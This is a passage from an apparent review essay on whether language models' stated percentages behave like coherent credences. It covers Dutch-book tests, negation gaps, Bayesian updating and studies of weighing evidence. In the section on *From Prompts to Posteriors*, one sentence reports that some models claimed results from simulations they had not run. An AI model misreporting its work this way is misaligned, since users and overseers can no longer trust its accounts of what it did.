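The same saturated numbers seem to pass other tests of coherence. To say where the director of a certain film was born, a model has to identify the director and then name that person's birthplace. Its confidence in the full answer should equal its confidence about the director multiplied by its confidence about the birthplace given the director. By the third rule, it also shouldn't be more confident in the full answer than in the birthplace when it is given the director's name. A model that writes 100% every time passes both tests, because 1 × 1 = 1. It also passes a test of whether its confidence stays the same when a question is reworded.

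| Test | Stated probability | Sampling share |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the product of the two steps | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions that break the third rule | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average change after rewording | 0.025 | 0.163 |

The stated probabilities look far more coherent than the sampling shares on these three tests. But they fail badly when the test is the sum over rival answers, which sampling shares pass automatically because they are fractions of the same set of runs. Passing a test therefore means little unless the percentages vary enough that they could have failed it.

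### Replacing a claim with its opposite

Unclear prompts can't be the only cause of sums above 1. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found them even when the prompt explicitly requested a probability. The prompt defined 0 as certainly false, 0.5 as maximally uncertain and 1 as certainly true, and stated that the number never represents confidence in the response or agreement with other people.

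Imel and Qi studied simulations in which a language model plays people who revise their opinions after hearing from their neighbors. Each prompt contains a claim, the person's current probability for it and the neighbors' probabilities. To test consistency, they replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. For example, if a token can only be red or blue, a person who gives 25% to "the token is red" becomes one who gives 75% to "the token is blue". Both prompts contain the same information, so the model's two replies should sum to 1.

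The small model Qwen3-4B's replies about rival claims summed to 1.18 on average across 2,304 simulated situations. When the researchers put the official source about the claim back into the prompt, the average fell to 0.89. If the replies are endorsement scores, better information should shrink the excess over 1, but that doesn't explain why the sum fell below 1.

The model's replies also summed to 1.19 on average for 48 real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The average was 1.35 for claims the fact-checkers supported and 1.02 for claims they refuted. The average for refuted claims was close to 1 because sums above and below 1 cancelled out; the individual sums differed from 1 by 0.29 on average.

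Imel and Qi then tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, on 24 artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes. Replacing a claim with its opposite produced a gap two to ten times as large as the change from an ordinary paraphrase. The gap remained when they averaged 80 replies to each prompt, so random variation can't explain it. Many pairs were consistent, though. When the prompt included evidence that settled the matter, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs summed to exactly 1.

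Reminding the models that the two probabilities must sum to 1 made Gemma more consistent, but increased Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when the prompt contained no evidence. The models answered each prompt separately, so even with the reminder they had no access to the other probability.

A user who has both numbers can make them consistent. If a model gives *q*₀ to a claim and *q*₁ to its opposite, the corrected probability of the claim is

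R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2

Suppose a model gives 90% to "the compressor broke" and 50% to "the compressor didn't break". The second answer implies 50% for the first claim, so the corrected probability is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. The opposite claim gets 30%.

This correction never increases the average Brier score of the two answers. If their sum differs from 1 by δ, the correction lowers the average by δ²/4, which is 0.04 in the example. But the corrected answer can score worse than the better of the two original answers. If the compressor did break, the original 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, while the corrected 70% has a score of 0.09.

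Imel and Qi found the same limitation when they fed the corrected probabilities back into simulations for five rounds. The correction improved the final Brier score, averaged over the two wordings, for all three models, but it beat the better of the two wordings only for Gemma.

Additivity also doesn't determine which correction to use. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method would divide 90% by the total of 140%, giving 64% instead of 70%. Both methods produce numbers that sum to 100%, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the error in the original numbers or a check against the facts.

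### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

GPT-5 did far better than these small models in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The model answered 78 questions that people in an earlier study had answered shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, including how likely Donald Trump was to win Ohio and how likely Joe Biden was to win it. The researchers asked GPT-5 the questions 553 times, each time giving it the age, gender, education and home state of a different participant and telling it to answer as if it didn't know the result.

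The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the people. For the four possible combinations of winners in any two states, the sum differed from 1 by 0.001, compared with 1.25 for the people. On average, GPT-5 put Trump 84 percentage points ahead in Montana and Biden 39 points ahead in Michigan, so it didn't achieve this by giving the same answer everywhere. It wasn't simply repeating the results either, since it favored Trump in Georgia, which Biden won.

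However, Imannezhad and colleagues kept the last seven questions and answers in GPT-5's prompt to imitate human working memory. The six questions about a single candidate in a single state came first, so when GPT-5 gave its probability for the second candidate in Ohio, its answer for the first was always in the prompt. After writing 65% for Trump, it could get 35% for Biden by subtraction. The sums over four combinations are harder to explain this way, because the other three answers may not all have been in the prompt.

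GPT-5 was less consistent on the third rule. In 18.8% of its judgments about combinations, it committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a combination such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" above one of its parts. People did so in 58.5% of theirs. By that point in the experiment, GPT-5's answers about single states were usually no longer visible to it. We would expect this lower consistency if seeing earlier answers helps a model stay consistent, but the combined questions may also be harder.

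GPT-5 is much stronger than the small models that Imel and Qi tested, which probably explains part of the difference. But strength may not be enough, since GPT-4.1, also a large commercial model, gave at least 80% to each of ten incompatible answers about the Mufti of Tunisia.

The form of the question matters too. A question about Trump winning a state makes Biden the obvious alternative, whereas a question about an obscure official has many possible answers and no obvious rival. A small bias towards accepting each claim also adds up as the number of rivals grows. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.38 instead of the correct 0.33, and this excess of about 0.05 per label brought the sum for three labels to 1.14.

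Asking the questions together helps only if the model uses one answer to produce the next. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in a single request, its negation gap was still 0.064. By contrast, a chat model that can read its earlier replies can use them in later answers. GPT-5 also reasons before answering, which gives it a chance to do the arithmetic.

None of these experiments separates the three explanations by changing one factor at a time. A direct test would be to ask GPT-5 about Trump and Biden, and then about ten possible answers to an obscure question, with each claim in its own conversation. If the percentages still added up to about 100% in both cases, neither visible answers nor an obvious rival could explain its success.

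## What a failure to add up shows

If a model's percentages for rival claims don't add up, a bettor could make money from them whatever happens. Suppose the model trades tickets on the three freezer explanations at its stated prices of 70, 60 and 50 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its explanation is true. The bettor sells the model one of each for $1.80. Exactly one explanation is true, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 80 cents.

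Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of prices allows a guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book, exactly when no probability distribution could produce those prices. Searching for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of coherence for a finite set of claims.

### Guaranteed profit as a distance

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of stock returns, measured in units of each stock's recent standard deviation. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1, although the first two numbers sum to 0.7833.

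A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722, which leaves 0.0111. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the bettor's two tickets pays a third, which covers the third the bettor owes. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 0.0111 in both cases, and since the three stakes add up to 1, this is the profit per unit staked.

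With more events, Andrews and Sarkar use a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, to find the most profitable bets:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a sale, and the absolute values of the stakes can total at most 1.

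The result also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, raising the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up. The two quantities are equal because a guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit under any coherent probabilities q. That expected profit, Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), is at most the largest gap between q and p, and the minimax theorem implies that the best bets earn the smallest value of that gap over all coherent q. For the freezer, the profit is 0.80 on three tickets, or 0.267 per unit staked, and taking 26.7 points off each percentage brings the sum to 100%.

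### Forecasts from 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) from late 2025. Each prompt contained the stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days and asked about one event on the next day. The study built 14 such events from four ranges of return, and the models answered each question in a separate conversation.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021, meaning its probabilities were typically within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. Despite this hundredfold spread, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily returns are hard to predict, so good forecasters can't score much better than poor ones. The rankings by coherence and by Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation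 of 0.91.

GPT-OSS-120B's result counts against the endorsement reading, since there is no reason for ratings from 14 separate conversations to come so close to a single distribution. But these prompts make coherence unusually easy, because a model can count how many of the 60 returns fell in the range and report the fraction without any further opinion about the stock. The forecasts became more coherent when the prompt supplied the counts, and much less coherent when it told the model to count for itself and then apply its judgment, perhaps because the model adjusted the fractions differently for different questions.

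Incoherence also rose when the questions had more logical links. When Andrews and Sarkar added events that involved two stocks at once, the average profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Having more questions gives a bettor more opportunities, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Profit was higher for the more closely linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

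Irrelevant remarks could increase the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from remarks that expressed optimism or said "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Even mentioning morning coffee had a measurable effect. By contrast, asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated incoherence.

### Whether credences must be coherent

De Finetti's theorem applies to numbers, whatever they stand for. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. Incoherent percentages show that a model has no credences only if the percentages accurately report any credences it has and credences must be coherent.

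The second assumption is too strong. People's probability judgments often break the rules, yet we don't usually conclude that people have no degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a case where incoherence seems reasonable. Someone considers a complicated logical truth without knowing whether it is one. The axioms require a credence of 1, but 0.5 better reflects what the person knows. If forced to post odds, the person might still choose 0 or 1, because any number in between guarantees a loss, and their betting odds would then differ from their degree of belief.

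The threat of a sure loss does not prove that incoherence is irrational either. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and would be guaranteed a gain by taking the other side of the same bets at the same prices. Full coherence may also be impossible for any real believer. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of claims grows.

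Coherence is therefore better treated as a standard for credences than as a condition for having them. But there must be some limit to how incoherent credences can be. If a model gives at least 80% to each of ten incompatible answers, as GPT-4.1 did about the Mufti of Tunisia, treating those percentages as its credences explains very little. A defender of the credence reading would have to say that the model's actual credences are more coherent than the percentages it stated.

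### Noise around a coherent credence

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), proposed that models, like people, might start from coherent probabilities and distort them in the process of making a judgment. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather in England. They then combined the replies into expressions that should equal zero, for example:

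P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

This expression adds two probabilities and subtracts one. When calculated from people's judgments, expressions with one more added term than subtracted terms are positive on average. The average is roughly twice as large when there are two more added terms than subtracted terms, and close to zero when the numbers are equal. The models showed the same pattern.

To explain it, Zhu and Griffiths used the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020). In this theory, a person imagines or remembers N cases and counts how often the event happens. Because a small sample can mislead, the person also adds β extra successes and β extra failures to the count. Suppose someone imagines one throw at a coconut, and it hits. With β = 1, the estimated probability of a hit is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, which is more sensible than the 100% that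 one hit alone would give.

The same sample gives 2/3 to "hits it and knocks it down" and 1/3 to "hits it but doesn't knock it down". These add up to 1, but they should add up to the 2/3 given to "hits it". The method improves accuracy but makes the estimates somewhat less coherent.

If the underlying credence is θ, the average estimate is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

The table applies this formula to freezer credences of 50%, 30% and 20%, with β = 1.

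| Cases imagined | Compressor | Power cut | Plug | Sum of the three | Plug plus its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 35% | 125% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 34% | 26% | 110% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In this version of the theory, the average sum for three rivals can't exceed 150%, so the theory can't explain an average of 180%. It also predicts that a claim and its negation sum to 100% on average, whereas endorsement scores could be high for both. Researchers can therefore tell the two explanations apart by averaging many replies to the negation test. Imel and Qi found gaps between opposite claims that remained after averaging over 80 replies, which is evidence against this kind of noise in the small models they tested.

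Zhu and Griffiths' results don't show whether a model's stated percentage is a probability or a strength-of-endorsement score. A model that added five points to every rating would produce the same pattern, and they point out that a model that always wrote 50% would too. Their argument that text prediction resembles the Bayesian Sampler is also tentative, because it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which may not be true of words.

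Random variation between replies can't fully explain the incoherence either. The models remained incoherent at a temperature of 0. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, averaging five replies helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical all five times.

### Different information in each prompt

Each question about the freezer mentions a different explanation, and its wording may affect the answer. Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor of text can give incoherent answers for this reason. Suppose half the text a model learns from comes from writers who blame the compressor, and half from writers who deny that it broke. The first group wrote 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual ones. The model then gives "the compressor broke" a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after a casual one. A bettor can buy a ticket for 30 cents, sell it for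 70, and keep 40 cents whatever happened to the freezer.

The model's probabilities are coherent within each style, and both sets correctly predict what an author would write. But the formality of a user's question isn't evidence about the freezer. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model in the proof already predicts the text perfectly. However, the theorem covers only training to predict text, and later training could reduce the problem.

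Dragonevskiy also measured the token probabilities of four small models. When the question format stayed the same, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024. When the format changed between Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false, the average profit was 0.02 to 0.15. In Qwen2.5-7B, the inconsistency was concentrated in certain subjects. Across negations and rewordings, the median profit was 0 for capital cities, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. These results fit the changed-context explanation, though we would also expect endorsement scores to be least consistent where a model knows least.

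A researcher could tell these two causes apart by listing all three freezer explanations in every prompt, with identical wording, and changing only which one the model has to rate. The excess over 100% should mostly disappear if differences in context caused it, but remain if the percentages are endorsement scores.

Andrews and Sarkar's basic test comes close to this design because all 14 prompts about a stock-day contained the same returns, so extra information is unlikely to have caused the incoherence that remained. But the remark about a gut feeling of 70% referred to an event in one conversation and to its opposite in another, so a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence had inconsistent evidence.

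### A distorted scale

A model might have credences of 50%, 30% and 20% but consistently distort them when it writes them down, giving 70%, 60% and 50%. Any other claim with a credence of 30% should then also come out as 60%. Researchers could fit a correction curve to some sets of rival claims, and the same curve should make the percentages in new sets add up to 100%. A single curve shouldn't work for endorsement scores, because claims with the same score can have different probabilities. The three freezer percentages alone can't distinguish these explanations, since a curve can be drawn through any three points. Saturation also makes the test harder, because no correction can separate credences that come out as the same number.

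Another approach is to look for more coherent probabilities inside the network. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, did this with Gemma 2 9B and questions about dice. They trained a second network to compress Gemma's internal activity into ten numbers. They required that reversing the sign of the first number turn the activity for an event into the activity for its opposite, so they could interpret that number as the logarithm of the event's odds.

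On new questions, the sum of the recovered probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.137 for the stated probabilities. But the method builds in much of this coherence. Without the sign-reversal step, the average difference was 0.346, worse than for the stated probabilities. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones, and dividing each stated pair by its sum reduced the difference to 0.002. Gemma's internal activity contains information about the probabilities of dice rolls, but the experiment doesn't establish that the stated numbers come from a coherent belief.

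In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) didn't impose coherence in this way. They used probes to estimate the probabilities 12 models assign to individual statements and to conditional ones, such as "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Paris is in France". At most 0.21% of the combinations were exactly coherent, but the typical distance from coherence was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. They trained the probes on statements labeled true, false or neither, so some of this near-coherence may come from the labels. Still, the results are compatible with Keeling and Street's suggestion that models have credences that current measurements fail to track.

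### No stable state

A model may also have no settled view of the freezer, and produce a percentage from whatever the prompt happens to suggest. Repeating an identical prompt can't rule this out, so a better test is to ask about one claim in many equivalent wordings, with and without irrelevant remarks. An endorsement score should stay about the same across them. If the model has no settled view, the numbers should scatter, and they shouldn't predict what it does later.

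The effect of a remark about coffee suggests some instability of this kind, even in a fairly coherent model. But Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give its answer to a user, so something stable must underlie it in those cases.

The answer may differ from claim to claim. For each statement a model seemed to believe, Dies and colleagues took the other statements it didn't reject and measured what share of them left the belief intact when added as a condition. This share typically averaged 88% for the locations of cities and 71% for the uses of medicines. They also picked pairs of beliefs that looked equally strong and had a simulated user dispute them three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable belief moved more on average. The differences were small, and only 11 were clearly above zero.

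### Coherence without credences

Passing a coherence test doesn't prove that a model has credences either. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions together, it could make the answers consistent by arithmetic alone. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. That forecaster might have absurd credences, but a program that prints the same forecasts would also pass without needing any credences.

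Training for coherence can produce equally uninformative probabilities. Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its token probabilities. The median profit from betting on claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers to reasoning questions were no better than chance. Some failures came from assigning every claim a probability of about 50%, and others from extreme probabilities that were coherent but wrong. Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly fixed this, and the model then answered 85% of new factual questions correctly while remaining coherent.

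A wider range of tests makes it harder for uninformative answers to pass as coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten checks to forecasts of real events. A model that answers 50% every time passes several of them, including those for negation and paraphrase. It fails the check that the probability of A and B both happening equals P(A) × P(B given A), because 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, not 0.50.

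Paleka and colleagues' main measure is also a guaranteed profit, but it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. If a model gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the sum is off by 0.1. The sum is off by the same amount if the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs, while Paleka and colleagues' gives about 0.01 for the first and 0.06 for the second. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the negation pairs and 56% of the paraphrases that the researchers made from questions on forecasting sites.

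They also tried correcting GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing inconsistent answers with consistent ones. This improved performance on the checks they used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve performance on the other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

More consistent models tended to be more accurate, partly because stronger models are better at both. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) reports a similar link in people, which the Bayesian Sampler can reproduce. In that model, people judge probabilities by imagining cases, and imagining more cases makes their judgments both more coherent and more accurate, even if neither improvement causes the other.

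Paleka and colleagues found that some checks tracked accuracy better than others, depending on the rule tested. Failures of the negation check correlated with forecasting error at 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites, but at −0.36 on questions from news articles. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71, respectively.

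## Testing whether percentages change correctly with evidence

Percentages can add up correctly and still change incorrectly in response to new evidence. The rule for these changes, called conditionalization, is that after someone learns some evidence and nothing else, their new probability for a claim should equal their old probability for the claim given that evidence.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 20% to the explanation that somebody pulled the freezer's plug, then learns that a cleaner worked in the room overnight. Suppose also that a cleaner would have been there in 90% of cases where somebody pulled the plug, and in 30% of cases where nobody did. Out of 1,000 such cases, somebody pulled the plug in 200, and 180 of those involve a cleaner. So do 240 of the other 800. The plug is therefore to blame in 180 of the 420 cases with a cleaner, or 43%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation:

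P(plug | cleaner) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Statisticians call the 20% the prior, the 43% the posterior, and the 0.9 and 0.3 the likelihoods. The cleaner is three times as likely to have been there if somebody pulled the plug as if nobody did, so the odds that somebody pulled it triple from 1:4 to 3:4.

A rating of how strongly the evidence favors the plug doesn't depend on the prior. A model that compared only the two likelihoods might write 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But a single reply of 75% wouldn't show that the model was rating support, because people who have degrees of belief also tend to neglect the prior. A more informative test keeps the evidence the same and changes the prior.

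| Prior | Correct posterior | Rating of how far the evidence favors the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 75% |
| 20% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% | 75% |

In the last row, a model that replaced its prior with the rating would lower its percentage after receiving evidence for the claim.

### Supposing something and learning it

A prompt can present evidence as a supposition ("If a cleaner worked last night, how probable is it that somebody pulled the plug?") or as a fact ("A cleaner worked last night. How probable is it that somebody pulled the plug?"). Conditionalization requires the same answer to both, provided the model learns nothing else from the second prompt. In practice, the user's choice to mention the cleaner may also be a hint, so a small difference between the answers can be reasonable.

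Researchers often ask for the prior in one conversation and the posterior in another. The model therefore doesn't revise its estimate within a conversation, and the test is whether its answers to the two prompts are consistent.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) instead used a single conversation, where a model can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and asked how likely each was to be the doctor. They then revealed that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The models' new percentages were close to those Bayes' rule gives for their own priors and likelihoods.

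This test was easy to pass because, in at least 99% of trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the posterior 100% whatever the prior was. Claude's answers about the imagined pair also changed when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses in the United States perform surgery, perhaps because the earlier 0% left only one consistent answer. All 210 of its posteriors were 100% when it stated these likelihoods first, compared with a median of 95% when it stated them last.

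### The size of an update

Researchers can also test updates without asking for a percentage. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculated a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient from token probabilities. In one of their examples, the rival claims are that a speaker's favorite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker likes reading social observers. The calculation has four steps:

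1. Measure the probability of each name after "My favourite author is". The ratio of the two is the prior ratio.
2. Measure the probability of the sentence about social observers after a text that names each author as the favorite. This gives the likelihood ratio.
3. Measure the probability of each name again, now with the sentence about social observers in the text. This gives the posterior ratio.
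4. Take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the expected update, and the log of the posterior ratio minus the log of the prior ratio as the observed update.

Bayes' rule requires the two updates to be equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and preceding text.

The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Among the models for which the paper lists figures, a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters had the highest coefficient, 0.743.

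But a correlation doesn't measure whether updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. The models did move too little. In that Qwen model, the observed update rose by only 0.48 for each unit of expected update. At that rate, evidence that should raise the plug's percentage from 20% to 43% would raise it to only 30%.

A positive coefficient also doesn't rule out that the stated percentage is a rating of support. A model that ignored its prior and based its percentage only on the likelihoods would usually produce a positive coefficient too, because its percentages would still change more when the evidence was stronger.

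The method may also partly explain why the updates were small. A sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as on what it asserts, and Imran and colleagues found that updates fell furthest short where the evidence was least likely as text. They tested only models with no training after pretraining, and they caution that token probabilities may not match the beliefs a model acts on. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the percentages that a chat model writes.

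### Whether the prior predicts the update

Before the model is told whether a cleaner was there, its percentage for the plug should equal the average of the percentages it would give afterward, weighted by the chance of each. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. If that average were higher than the current percentage, the current percentage should already be higher. There is a 42% chance of a cleaner, which would raise the percentage from 20% to 43%, and a 58% chance of no cleaner, which would lower it to about 3%. The weighted average is 0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.03, or about 20%.

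He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. Over many questions, they fitted a straight line that predicts the update from the prior:

update = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the prior doesn't help predict the direction of the update. If it is positive, high percentages tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the update for a claim that starts at 90% is, on average, 8 points higher than for one that starts at 10%.

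The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions about which research papers to accept. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. The averages per step were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores.

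These percentages are GPT-4o's ratings of how confident the models' reasoning sounded, not percentages the models stated themselves. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but an essay can start with a balanced overview and end with a firm conclusion even if its writer never changed their mind. The ratings could therefore be measuring how strongly the models came to endorse a position as they argued for it.

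A positive score can also come from a poor prior. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will push the forecasts for the first group up and those for the second group down, on average, even if the forecaster handles it perfectly. Random error in the ratings can't explain the positive scores, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which lowers the score.

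*From Drift to Coherence* reports a violation that can be detected without a judge. When a model repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, its probabilities drifted in the early rounds, even though its only new input was its own earlier answers.

### Evidence as fact and as hearsay

Suppose the model doesn't know that a cleaner was there, but a colleague says so. If the colleague would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihoods are

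with the plug pulled: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

otherwise: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

and the posterior is 34% instead of 43%. Hearsay should move the percentage less than a known fact does, but it should move it in the same direction unless the speaker tends to say the opposite of the truth.

*Hearsay or Fact?*, published in October 2026, tested whether models' stated percentages change correctly with evidence. Each item contained a description of a scene, a statement about it and an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the "learned" wording, the percentages moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points in all 15 configurations of model and settings. With the "someone said" wording, they moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the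 15.

Percentages should move less when evidence is presented as hearsay than as fact, but part of the reduction came from movements in the wrong direction. With hearsay, these rose from 9.2% to 11.7% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 16.3% to 22.1% for the small model OLMo-2-7B. OLMo also discounted hearsay only when it was helpful. Helpful sentences raised its percentages by 14.4 points as facts and 4.7 as hearsay, while unhelpful ones lowered them by about 26 points in both versions.

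The study can't show whether any update was the right size, because its items specify only the direction in which the percentage should move. Saturation also hid some updates, since a claim already at 100% can't rise, and between 25% and 42% of the replies from the three main configurations were at most 5 or at least 95. Prompting for five weighted estimates instead made extreme values rarer, but it also reduced OLMo's average movement from 20.0 points to 6.3. If the percentage simply reported a credence, the format of the request shouldn't make that much difference.

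Irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a percentage. In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), passages taken from unrelated questions lowered GPT-4o's average confidence in its answers to science questions from 92.5% to 86.1%. Part of the drop may be justified, because each percentage is for whichever answer the model gives, and some of the passages led it to a different answer.

The same study included passages that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. With these passages, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 88%, but its average confidence fell from 92.5% to 90.2%. This is consistent with the percentage being a rating of how well founded an answer sounds. It is also consistent with a cautious probability estimate, since GPT-4o had no evidence that the guesses in this dataset were always right.

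### Bayes' rule with and without reasoning

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can calculate updated probabilities when a prompt contains everything they need. The researchers invented families of proteins and experiments for telling them apart, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The prompt listed eight possible proteins, their prior probabilities, the chances of each experimental result and the results so far. The model then wrote a probability for each protein.

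Without reasoning, none of the five open models updated accurately. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. When the models also chose the experiments, their final probability for the true protein was more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner's.

With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact answers. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version, where the likelihoods had no exact formula, models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they hadn't run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the ideal reasoner.

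In a second task, the model tried to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The task had no official likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues calculated the correct posterior from the model's own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

These experiments show that current models can update probabilities by Bayes' rule when a prompt presents the task as a probability problem. But a question about a broken freezer doesn't give priors and likelihoods, so the model has to supply them, and it may not treat the question as a calculation.

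### The amount of evidence behind a percentage

Two identical percentages should sometimes change by different amounts after the same evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in 2 tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is 50% for both. After one more head, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%.

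In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether models keep track of this difference. In their terms, a belief's content is its current prediction, and its weight is the number of new observations the belief is worth. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of coin tosses or a count of heads and tails. After adding new tosses, they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss.

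To measure the weight, they varied the proportion of heads in the old tosses and in the new ones, and estimated how much each affected the answer:

answer = constant + a × old proportion + S × new proportion

weight = number of new tosses × a / S

An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones counts the old proportion four times as heavily as the new one. Multiplying that ratio by the 16 new tosses gives a weight of 64, the number of old tosses.

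The record and the summary contain the same evidence, so both should have a weight of 64. Across the nine models, the record's weight ranged from 20 to 53 and the summary's from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues selected records and summaries for which a model's answers were within 2 percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In five of the six models tested this way, one answer moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other, though which of the two moved further varied.

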